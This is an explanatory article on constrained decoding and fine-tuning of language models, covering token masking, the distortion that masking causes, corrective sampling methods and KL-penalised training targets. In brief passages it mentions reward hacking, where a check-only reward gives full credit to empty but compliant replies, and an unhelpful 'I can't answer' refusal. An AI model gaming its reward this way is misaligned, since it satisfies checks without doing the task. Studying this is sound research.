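# Constraint satisfaction and response quality in guided decoding and fine-tuning of language models

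## What it means to constrain a language model's output

A constraint is a stated condition that a large language model's output must meet besides answering the request, such as a polite tone, a maximum length or a format that other software can read. Formats matter more than they used to because language models now work inside larger software systems, and Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, point out that a single missing brace can make the next step in such a system fail. Developers can state the constraint in the prompt, alter the model's choice of words as it generates text, or train the model further. Any of these methods can make the answer clumsier, less relevant or wrong.

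A user might ask a language model to explain why the sky is blue, as JSON with two fields. JSON is a data notation that puts named fields and their values between curly braces. Both the explanation and the format are easy, but a model can get one right and the other wrong.

### Tokens, probabilities and masks

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole text, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the product of these steps. For three tokens:

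P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

Token masking steps in between the model's probabilities and the pick. Suppose the model is halfway through the explanation of the blue sky and has written "Sunlight scatters off air". Suppose also that only four tokens have any real chance of coming next:

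| Next token | Probability before the mask | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|
| molecules | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| particles | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| and | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| a line break | 0.20 | 0 |

JSON does not allow a raw line break inside a quoted value, so the mask sets its probability to zero. The other three probabilities add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 makes them sum to one again. Their order and ratios stay the same, so the mask has probably done no harm here. Masking is more of a problem at the start of the reply. Reddy and colleagues describe a model that puts most of its probability on conversational openings such as "Ok", while the format requires an opening brace, to which the model gives a low probability.

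Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe a checker that decides which tokens to block. It reads the text so far and marks each token in the vocabulary with a one if the text could still satisfy the constraint after that token is added, or a zero if the token must be blocked. For formats, the checker usually works from a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string. Much of the engineering difficulty arises because the grammar's units, such as braces, names and numbers, don't always match the model's tokens. A token may cover two of these units or only part of one.

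### Meeting the constraint and answering the question

The JSON requirement is a hard constraint because an output either meets it or does not, and a program can check which. A friendly tone would be a soft constraint, which an output can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Scoring it requires a classifier, which is a model trained to recognise the property, or a judge, who may be a person or another language model. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), makes much the same distinction. It puts formats, length and required or banned words under hard control, and safety, sentiment, style and topic under soft control. Concern about harmful text can lead to either a hard constraint, such as a list of banned words, or a soft one, such as a general demand for harmless text.

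Constraint satisfaction is the share of outputs that pass the check, or the share of individual constraints where a request contains several. Response quality is how well the output answers the request itself, in correctness, relevance, depth and fluency. This reply about the sky has perfect constraint satisfaction:

`{"cause": "light", "explanation": "The sky is blue because of light."}`

It is valid JSON with two fields, and it explains nothing. The next reply does explain something:

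`Sure! {"cause": "scattering", "explanation": "Air molecules scatter blue light more than red, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky."}`

The word "Sure!" in front of the brace makes the whole reply invalid, and a program that expects JSON will reject it.

The same two failures occur in real experiments. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle with some hours free. Under a mask, the model wrote a well-formed formula that charged for the free hours. Without the mask, and with room to reason first, it wrote a formula of the right shape but left a bracket open, so no program could run it. A response can also satisfy a soft constraint without being useful. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user insults someone's child, and the reply "I can't answer" is perfectly safe but doesn't help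 the user.

### Prompting, guided decoding and fine-tuning

Prompting means putting the constraint into words. The prompt for the sky question might name the two fields, describe the format in full or include a few finished examples. Prompting requires only the ability to send text to a model, so it can be used with any model and any constraint that a person can describe. According to *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), it adds very little computation and handles complex constraints easily. The model does have to process the added instructions on every call. Prompting also gives no guarantee, since the model may write "Sure!" anyway, and it depends on earlier training to follow instructions. *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (2023) turned constraints on keywords, length and style into plain instructions and fine-tuned a model to follow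 them, as an alternative to decoding methods that could lower the quality of the text.

Guided decoding covers every method that changes which tokens a model outputs without changing its weights. Token masking, the strictest version, needs a checker and access to the next-token probabilities. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that services such as OpenAI's did not expose these probabilities, so the method could not be used with their models. Providers have since built masking into their products. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, list OpenAI's structured outputs among the systems with built-in support, although the Anthropic and xAI models in their tests offered it only for JSON.

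Masking requires preparing each new grammar once, then adds time to every token. Existing tools took tens of minutes to prepare common grammars until Park and colleagues cut that time by a factor of about 18. Their system adds 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. Masking guarantees a hard constraint, provided that the model gets to finish its reply and the software works correctly, but Park and colleagues found existing tools that blocked tokens they should have allowed or never finished processing a simple grammar.

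Soft guidance raises or lowers token probabilities but leaves every token possible. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) describes the common form, weighted decoding, in which a score function for the wanted property adjusts the model's own score for each candidate token. Suppose the sky explanation is for a small child, and the model gives "scatters" a probability of 0.6 and "bounces" 0.4. If the guidance triples the weight of "bounces", the weights become 0.6 and 1.2, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.33 and 0.67. The simpler word is now more likely, but the model can still produce "scatters", so soft guidance can't guarantee the wanted property. It also needs access to the token probabilities and a scorer that runs repeatedly as the text grows.

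Activation steering is a closely related method that changes the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers, to push the output towards or away from a property. Liang and colleagues, who call it latent space manipulation, consider it especially suited to subtle shifts in sentiment or style. Developers can use it only if they have access to the model's internals.

Search and resampling work on whole outputs or on several partial ones. The simplest procedure generates a complete reply, checks it, and starts again if it fails. This requires a checker but no token probabilities, so it works even with a closed model. Any reply it returns is certain to pass, but it may take a long time to return one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for test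 scripts for the SQLite database, only 2 of 500 attempts satisfied the grammar. At that rate, a user would need to generate about 250 replies to get one that passes. Beam search avoids this waste by keeping several masked partial replies at once and continuing the most probable, but every call requires more computation as the number of replies kept increases.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's training on examples of the wanted output, here questions paired with good two-field JSON answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, with the starting model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces several replies to each prompt, a program checks them,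 and training makes the passing replies more likely. Lambert notes that such a checker can cover precise instructions with many acceptable answers, so nobody has to write a reference answer. A checker for the sky request would parse the reply and count the fields. It would also give the empty explanation full reward, unless the developer added some reward for quality. Many training recipes also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

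Fine-tuning requires suitable data and access to either the model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. Most of the added computation happens before the model is used, and the amount can be large. Lambert quotes the team behind Olmo 3, an open model, on training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning version. Supervised fine-tuning alone took four parallel runs of 36 hours, each on 256 graphics processors, and a later extension of the reinforcement learning ran for 21 days on 224. Tuning for a single constraint can take far less computation than these runs, which were for a general-purpose model. After fine-tuning, each call takes about as much computation as before. Banerjee and colleagues stress that fine-tuning does not guarantee that any particular output will comply.

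In practice, developers combine these methods. A system that masks for JSON will normally request JSON in the prompt too. Lee and colleagues excluded masking without any mention of the format from their experiments because it produced incoherent output. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) train a model with the mask already on. The model learns to produce good replies among the valid ones, and afterwards it needs only the mask and greedy decoding. This moves the computation for searching from every call to a single training phase, while the mask still guarantees the format.

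### Where the loss of quality can come from

One possible cause is that the sampling method distorts the model's choices. A mask checks only whether a token can still lead to some valid ending, not how probable or sensible that ending is. Tuccio and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the grammar forbids the model's likely next words, "great" and "huge". Greedy decoding then picks "real" from the improbable tokens that remain, and the text continues to "real disaster", although the correct answer, "major success", was equally valid. Soft guidance can also distort the choices if its scores influence them too strongly.

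Another possibility is that the model's own valid answers are poor. Resampling would generate many unconstrained replies to the sky request and keep only the valid ones. These follow the conditional distribution, which is the model's own probabilities over whole outputs, restricted to valid outputs and rescaled to sum to one. No mask has distorted these probabilities, but the valid replies may still be worse explanations than the same model gives in plain prose. Lee and colleagues attribute one such loss of quality to the prompt, since a request for a format requires the model to work out its answer and produce valid structure in the same output. Better sampling cannot fix this, but a better model, more training or a different prompt might.

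Finally, the constraint may leave no room for a good answer. If each of the two JSON fields could hold only a single word, no method could produce a decent explanation of the sky. Banerjee and colleagues study a less obvious case, in which the grammar has room for the final answer but not for the reasoning that leads to it. For example, a strict yes-or-no format gives the model one token in which to solve the whole problem. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) count masking as harmless only if the correct answer is among the permitted ones. When it is not, the remedy is to loosen the constraint.

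It can be hard to tell which of these causes produced a given failure. Reddy and colleagues report a model that was asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object containing only an answer field. Under masking it gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct 14. They attribute the error to distortion, because the early formatting tokens had almost no probability and forcing them led the model to produce text it would hardly ever write. But the format also left no space for the remaining algebra, which could also explain the error. Their remedy would help in either case, because it lets the model write an unconstrained draft and then produce the masked reply with that draft in view. Lee and colleagues use a cleaner test, in which they keep the prompt the same and switch only the mask on and off, so any difference in accuracy comes from the mask.

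## Theory: what blocking tokens does to the model's probabilities

A mask keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but it can change the ratios between the probabilities of whole replies. A model may give one valid reply six times the probability of another, yet produce the less probable one more often when the mask is on. Even so, masking never makes a correct, valid answer less likely than it was without the mask. Both statements can be proved, and they are consistent because the first is about how likely valid replies are relative to each other, while the second compares the same answer's probability with and without the mask.

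### The masked and conditional distributions

Let Zₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask permits at step t, which was 0.80 in the example of the blue sky. The mask divides each permitted token's probability by Zₜ. Multiplying the steps together gives the masked distribution, which is the probability of each complete valid reply x when the mask is on:

P_mask(x) = P(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

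Here P(x) is the probability of the same reply without a mask, and n is its length in tokens. The conditional distribution, which a developer gets by resampling until a reply passes the check, has a different divisor:

P_cond(x) = P(x) / Z

Z is the probability that a single unconstrained reply is valid. It is the same for every reply, so the conditional distribution preserves the ratios between valid replies. The product of the Zₜ values varies between replies, and it is small when the model put most of its probability on blocked tokens along the way. Dividing by a small product raises a reply's probability a lot, so masking boosts replies that needed a lot of forcing more than replies the model would have written by itself.

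A decoder could sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time if it knew, for each candidate token, the probability that the unmasked model would go on to finish a valid reply. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this probability future validity, and *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it expected future grammaticality. The decoder would multiply each token's probability by its future validity and rescale. A mask instead multiplies the probability of every permitted token by 1 and that of every other token by 0.

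Nie and colleagues prove that the masked and conditional probabilities are equal at a step only if every permitted token has the same future validity. This condition roughly holds in the middle of a free-text field, where almost any word can lead to a valid ending. It fails where one token starts a branch of the format that is easy to complete and another starts a hard one.

### Two worked examples

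Park and colleagues devised a format that accepts only five-bit strings and requires any string starting with 0 to be 00000. A string starting with 1 can continue in any way, so there are 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work through this example for a model that picks each bit uniformly at random, which gives each of the 32 possible strings a probability of 1/32.

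At the first step the mask permits both bits, so half of all replies start with 0. After that 0, the mask permits only another 0, so Zₜ is 1/2 at each of the four remaining steps. The product of the Zₜ values is 1/16, so the probability of 00000 rises from 1/32 to 1/2. After a 1, the mask blocks nothing, so the other sixteen valid strings stay at 1/32. The conditional distribution instead divides the probability of every valid string by Z = 17/32, which gives each one 1/17.

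| Reply | No mask | Masked | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Park and colleagues tested the format on Mixtral, an open model, by asking it for a binary string that ends in 1. About 90% of its strings ended in 1 without the mask, but only 30% did with it, because the mask forced any string that began with 0 to become 00000.

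A second example shows how the distortion can affect accuracy. The model starts its reply with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4), and the format allows only one ending after each. Without a mask, the model writes the valid ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Reply | No mask | Masked | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reply starting with A | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.143 |
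| Valid reply starting with B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.857 |
| Invalid replies | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, the model produces the valid A reply with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the valid B reply with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The mask permits both A and B, so the probabilities of the first choice stay at 0.6 and 0.4. It then forces the valid ending, which raises the probability of the B reply to 0.40. Resampling until the reply is valid accepts 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42 of attempts, so it takes 1/0.42, or about 2.4, attempts on average. It returns the B reply with probability 0.36/0.42, or about 0.857.

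Alpay and Senturk (2026) give a similar example in *Attention Meets Reachability*, where the less probable first token is also less likely to lead to a valid output. Its probability is 0.4 under the mask and about 0.06 under the conditional distribution. In each example, the mask gives too much probability to the branch that the model would rarely have completed validly.

The size of the error at one step depends on how widely future validity varies. Nie and colleagues express it as a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. Write Φ for a token's future validity and Φ̄ for the average of Φ under the mask. The KL divergence from the conditional to the masked distribution is then the average of log(Φ/Φ̄), taken over tokens drawn from the conditional distribution. In the example with A and B, Φ̄ is 0.42 and the divergence is:

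0.143 × log(0.1/0.42) + 0.857 × log(0.9/0.42) ≈ 0.45

They also measured the gap between the masked and conditional distributions for whole replies from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It is 0.46 in the example with A and B. For small JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, so the two distributions hardly overlapped. The bracket format is an extreme case, since the model had only about one chance in ten million of producing a valid string unaided, which made resampling until one appeared impractical.

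### Why masking cannot lower the probability of a correct valid answer

Nguyen and colleagues start from the same formula for the masked distribution. They hold fixed the prompt and any reasoning that the model has already written, and look only at the final answer. Let x* be the correct answer, and suppose that it satisfies the constraint. Then:

P_mask(x*) = P(x*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ) ≥ P(x*)

Each Zₜ is a share of the total probability, so it is at most 1, and so is the product. Dividing P(x*) by the product therefore cannot make it smaller. The correct answer becomes more likely if the mask removes any token that had a positive probability at some step on the way to it, and otherwise its probability stays the same. The argument also covers questions with several correct answers, provided that all of them are valid, because the mask cannot make any of them less likely.

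The mask moves probability from invalid replies to all the valid ones, including those that are wrong. The distortion comes from how it divides that probability among them.

The proof compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, in which an invalid reply counts as a failure. The distortion result compares masking with resampling until a reply is valid. If B is the correct answer in the second example, masking succeeds 40% of the time, which is more than a single unmasked attempt (36%) but far less than resampling (86%).

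Real tasks can show the same order. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Spider, a benchmark for turning questions about a database into SQL queries. The model scored 53.1% without a mask and 55.9% with one. Correcting the masked replies towards the conditional distribution raised the score to 59.7%.

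The conditional distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities among valid replies, so moving closer to it improves accuracy only where those probabilities favor correct replies. If A is the correct answer in the example, resampling returns it only 14% of the time, while masking returns it 60% of the time.

Greedy decoding needs a separate argument because it always takes the most probable token. If the unmasked greedy reply is already valid, the mask permits every token in it, and each is still the most probable after the mask removes other tokens. The masked reply is therefore identical, so masking can change only greedy replies that would have failed the check. The replacement may be bad, as in the example from Tuccio and colleagues where the mask led to "real disaster", but a program would have rejected the original reply anyway.

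### Where the guarantee stops

The proof does not apply if the constraint excludes the correct answer. If a field accepts only whole numbers and the answer is 2.5, the mask reduces the probability of a correct reply to zero. Nguyen and colleagues consider this easy to avoid in practice by constraining only the format and letting the answer field hold any value. A developer who adds tighter rules, such as a list of permitted values or a maximum length, has to make sure they allow the correct answer.

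The proof also counts every invalid reply as wrong, even if a person could read it. Suppose a model answers correctly in plain prose 70% of the time, correctly in valid JSON 20% of the time and wrongly in valid JSON 10% of the time. A program that needs JSON gets the right answer from 20% of these replies, and a human reader gets it from 90%. The proof guarantees only that the masked model will be right at least 20% of the time. If it were right 60% of the time, accuracy would rise by 40 percentage points for the program but fall by 30 for the reader. For software that can recover answers from untidy text, the reader's 90% is the more relevant baseline.

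The guarantee weakens again when the mask covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases. Success is impossible if the constraint excludes all sound reasoning and the correct answer, and certain if it permits only sound reasoning and the correct answer. In the third case, which includes practical constraints, the mask excludes some good reasoning and some bad. Every permitted combination of reasoning and answer then gains probability, but the model loses the correct answers it would have reached through excluded reasoning. The theory does not determine whether the gain or the loss is larger.

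Finally, the comparison requires the same prompt with and without the mask, as in the tests by Lee and colleagues, because asking for JSON changes the model's probabilities even without a mask.

A mask can even fail to produce the required format when replies have a maximum length. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that keeps opening JSON braces. The mask permits each new brace because a later one could close it, but the reply reaches the limit before the braces are closed. The paper's remedy is a mask that tracks how many tokens remain and blocks any token after which the reply could not be completed within the limit. This works for constraints that a finite automaton, a checker with a fixed number of states, can express.

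### Correcting the distortion

Calculating future validity exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every valid ending. Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for context-free grammars, the type that describes most programming languages, even if the language model ignores context. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as a broad class of counting problems for which no efficient general method is known. Practical corrections therefore estimate future validity or sample without calculating it.

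#### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues estimate future validity from the replies the model has already produced. Their algorithm starts as ordinary masking and treats the future validity of every permitted token as 1. After each reply, it looks up how much probability the mask blocked at every step. It then works backwards from the end of the reply and lowers its estimate for each point.

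In the example with A and B, suppose the first reply starts with A. Only 0.1 of the probability after A leads to a valid ending, so the algorithm lowers A's weight from 0.6 to 0.06 for the next reply. B's weight stays at 0.4 until a reply passes through B, then falls to 0.36. From then on, the algorithm samples from the conditional distribution.

Real formats have far more than two branches, and the algorithm learns about them slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral 7B, and on some problems the estimates barely improved. On one problem that required a small string-processing program, 1,588 of the 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under plain masking. But on another, 69 were correct, compared with 363 under masking, which happened to be biased towards the most likely program. Overall, Park and colleagues report no strong effect on solving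 the tasks. The estimates also depend on the prompt, so the algorithm has to start learning again for each new one.

#### Replacing a reply step by step

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which improves a reply through repeated random replacement. The sampler generates a masked reply, then a new one, and switches to the new one with some probability. It can write the new reply from scratch or keep the beginning of the old one. When it writes from scratch, the probability of switching is the new reply's product Z₁ × … × Zₙ divided by the old reply's product, capped at 1.

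In the example, this product is 0.1 for the A reply and 0.9 for the B reply. The sampler therefore always accepts a switch from A to B, and accepts a switch from B to A only one time in nine. The probability of ending with B rises from 0.40 to 0.61 after one round and to 0.856 after ten. Each round requires generating up to one extra reply.

In their tests on small synthesis problems, ten rounds reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, depending on how the sampler proposed replacements. They also used the replies as starting inputs for a fuzzer, which looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. The fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code when it started from the corrected replies, against 28.3% with masked replies. With only two rounds, coverage was about the same as with masking. Fuzzing is a favourable test for these corrections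 because it requires varied valid inputs, and a mask may concentrate on a few. A developer who needs a single good answer may gain less.

#### Weighting several partial replies

Sequential Monte Carlo develops several replies in parallel. Loula and colleagues usually run ten. At each step their method:

1. adds a masked token to every unfinished reply;
2. multiplies each reply's weight by Zₜ, the share of the probability that the mask left in place;
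3. when the weights have become very uneven, draws a new set of ten from the current set in proportion to the weights, so that promising replies multiply and weak ones disappear.

Of ten replies sampled in the example, about six start with A and four with B. The next step gives each A reply a weight of 0.1 and each B reply a weight of 0.9. The totals are 0.6 and 3.6, so B has 3.6/4.2 = 0.857 of the weight, the same as its share under the conditional distribution. A small set of replies only approximates that distribution, and if none of the ten starts with B, reweighting cannot add a B reply.

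Weighting alone, without the redrawing in step 3, produced the rise from 55.9% to 59.7% on Spider. In generating drug-like molecules, it raised the average quality score from 0.189 to 0.228 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made no significant difference on a third task, stating the goal of a planning problem in a formal language, where the model was right less than 10% of the time. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest compared with those from the other parts of their system. The largest improvements came when they also ran checks that were too slow for a mask, such as simulating a plan, and used the results to redistribute computation during generation. The full system scored 62.0% on Spider, 0.577 on molecules and 41.9% on planning goals. Much of that improvement comes from the additional information in the checks, so it is weak evidence of how much harm masking does.

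Ten parallel replies need about ten times as much generation as one, and the slow checks rarely add more than 30 milliseconds per token. Two later methods reduce this overhead. The method in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) avoids checking the whole vocabulary at every step, which reduces the number of checks by orders of magnitude. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a simpler probabilistic model, to imitate the language model. They use its estimates of the probability of a valid ending to steer each reply from the start, so they need far fewer parallel replies.

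#### Resampling without repeating mistakes

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exactness of plain resampling but wastes fewer attempts. The model writes without a mask while a checker records every token that would have broken the format at each point. The sampler stores these invalid continuations in a tree, subtracts their probability from all later attempts, and discards the reply if it is invalid.

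If the first attempt in the example goes wrong after A, the weight of A falls from 0.6 to 0.06, as it does in the algorithm of Park and colleagues. Unlike that algorithm, this sampler starts again from the beginning instead of forcing the reply to continue along a bad branch, so even the first reply it accepts follows the conditional distribution. The average number of attempts in the example falls from 2.4 to about 1.65.

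Parys and colleagues compared several methods on the 1,034 development questions in Spider, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Replies generated per question | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Plain resampling | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| Resampling that stores dead ends | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| MCMC, from Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues | 10 | 56.9% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, from Lipkin and LeBrun | 10 | 56.7% |

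The corrected methods all score within about a point of each other and four to five points above masking. Since plain resampling does as well as any other method here, the gain must come from sampling the right distribution, and storing the dead ends only reduces the computation needed. When a model already produces valid replies about half the time, a developer can get most of the benefit by checking each reply and resampling if it is invalid.

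Resampling is much less practical when valid replies are rare. The improved sampler needed 440 attempts to collect 100 valid XML files for fuzzing, while plain resampling had not collected 100 after 2,000 attempts. When Parys and colleagues asked two Qwen models for SQLite test scripts, with the grammar in the prompt, none of the exact methods produced 100 valid scripts within 2,000 attempts. Storing dead ends helps least when a reply can go wrong only near its end, because each failure then rules out just one of many possible beginnings. Parys and colleagues recommend approximate methods for such cases.

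#### Reading future validity from the parser

Özgü and colleagues do the heavy computation once for each combination of model and grammar, before any requests arrive. They generate 1,000 replies from the model without a mask, run the grammar's parser over them, and label every token according to whether its reply turned out valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict whether the finished reply will be valid from the parser's position in the grammar, the partly written symbol and the candidate token. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each permitted token by this prediction. The decoder still applies the mask, so the format remains guaranteed.

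Across 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the simplest version that used all three inputs lowered the average KL divergence from about 0.16 to 0.04. A reply took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for masking alone and 16.6 for Park and colleagues' algorithm. Özgü and colleagues think the correction saves time by avoiding the long endings that a mask sometimes forces. The correction came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did on three of four SQL queries from Spider, but was further away on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables. They did not measure correctness, so it is unclear whether the method would match the gains from resampling on Spider.

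#### Moving the correction into training

Tuccio and colleagues tested their method, which applies the mask during training, on translating into sign-language notation, classifying documents and labelling names. It raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over the model without this training but with the same mask and greedy decoding. On two of the three tasks, it matched or beat weighting methods that generated ten times as much text.

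The reward combined the probability that the original model assigned to the reply with how well that model could reconstruct the input from the reply. Training on either measure alone sometimes made the model worse. Rewarding only probability tended to favour generic replies that dropped information from the input, so a model's most probable valid replies may not be the most useful.

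## Theory: soft guidance and fine-tuning aim at the same distribution

The conditional distribution gives every invalid reply zero probability, so it suits only hard constraints. A soft constraint, such as a friendly tone, needs a target distribution that makes a reply more likely the better it meets the constraint. Soft guidance and fine-tuning with a KL penalty can share such a target but approximate it in different ways.

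### The shared target

Write y for a complete reply and p(y) for the probability that the model gives it in answer to the request. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y among replies that meet the constraint is:

p(y | constraint met) = p(constraint met | y) × p(y) / p(constraint met)

The first factor measures compliance. For a hard constraint it is 1 or 0, which gives the conditional distribution again. For a friendly tone it might be a classifier's estimated probability that the reply is friendly, say 0.8. The second factor, p(y), reflects what the model has learned about answering the request. The denominator is the same for every reply. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training reward based only on a program's check includes the first factor but omits the second.

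Fine-tuning with a KL penalty starts from a different formula. Let π be the fine-tuned model's distribution over replies, r(y) the reward for a reply, and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise:

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ p)

The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/p(y)) over replies drawn from π. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is:

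π\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective in terms of π\*:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

The two formulas agree if the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 1, because exp(r(y)/β) is then that probability. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) identifies this reward with classifier guidance, a technique from image generation. For other values of β, exp(r(y)/β) is the classifier's probability raised to the power 1/β, so a smaller β gives the constraint more influence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a large β updates the original model only modestly.

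For a hard constraint, let the reward be 1 for a valid reply and 0 for an invalid one. The target then multiplies the weight of every valid reply by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β shrinks, the invalid replies' share falls towards zero while the ratios between valid replies stay the same, so π\* approaches the conditional distribution. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, reach the conditional distribution by another argument, which is that it has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of all distributions that contain only valid replies.

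Setting β to exactly zero, unlike making it very small, removes the penalty that preserves the original ratios. A model that always gives the same valid reply then earns full reward. Korbak and colleagues note that if a single reply has the highest reward, the unpenalised optimum puts all its probability on that reply, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

### An example with three responses

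Suppose a model can give only three responses to a request with a hard constraint. The first is a good answer that breaks the constraint, with probability 0.70 and quality 9 out of 10. The second is good and compliant, with probability 0.05 and quality 8. The third is compliant but nearly empty, with probability 0.25 and quality 2. The reward is 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise.

At β = 1, the weights of the compliant responses grow by a factor of 2.718, to 0.136 and 0.680. The total weight is 0.70 + 0.136 + 0.680 = 1.516, and dividing by it gives the second row of this table:

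| Target | Good, non-compliant | Good, compliant | Empty, compliant | Compliance | Mean quality | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 30% | 7.2 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 54% | 5.8 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 76% | 4.4 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 98% | 3.1 | 1.11 |
| Limit of small β | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 100% | 3.0 | 1.20 |

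Training at β = 1 would stop at 54% compliance because the objective is highest there. The objective is 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42 in the second row, compared with 0.30 for the unchanged model and 1 − 1.20 = −0.20 for full compliance.

Every row is an exact optimum, so the fall in mean quality from 7.2 to 3.0 is not due to sampling or training error. The model's compliant responses are empty five times out of six, and a reward that checks only compliance doesn't change that ratio. As β falls, probability moves from a noncompliant answer of quality 9 to two compliant answers whose average quality is 3.

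### Soft guidance: predicting whether the finished reply will comply

Bayes' rule also applies one token at a time. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the finished reply will comply if it chooses that token. This extends the idea of future validity to soft constraints.

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) train a small classifier to estimate this chance. They label each training text by whether it has the wanted property, then use every prefix of that text as a separate example with the same label. The classifier learns to estimate how likely an unfinished text is to have the property once it is complete. In one example, the model had to end a ten-syllable line of verse with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, it wrote "pretty clear" instead of just "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

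Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on GPT-2 Medium, an early open model, with 154 opening lines taken from Shakespeare's couplets. A program checked the metre, the rhyme and whether the new line ended a sentence. The new lines passed 44% of the time with FUDGE, 21% with a fine-tuned GPT-2, and never with the unmodified model. Perplexity rose from 44.3 for the unmodified model to 55.8 after fine-tuning and 70.9 with FUDGE, so the methods that met the constraints more often also produced less predictable text.

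In a separate test on topics, Yang and Klein also tried guidance without prediction, which added a fixed bonus to a list of topic words. It often repeated those words, and human raters gave it 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, against 4.2 for FUDGE. FUDGE also beat fine-tuning on topic and fluency, but the fine-tuned model was trained on GPT-2's own output, which they suspect made it more repetitive. The result is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

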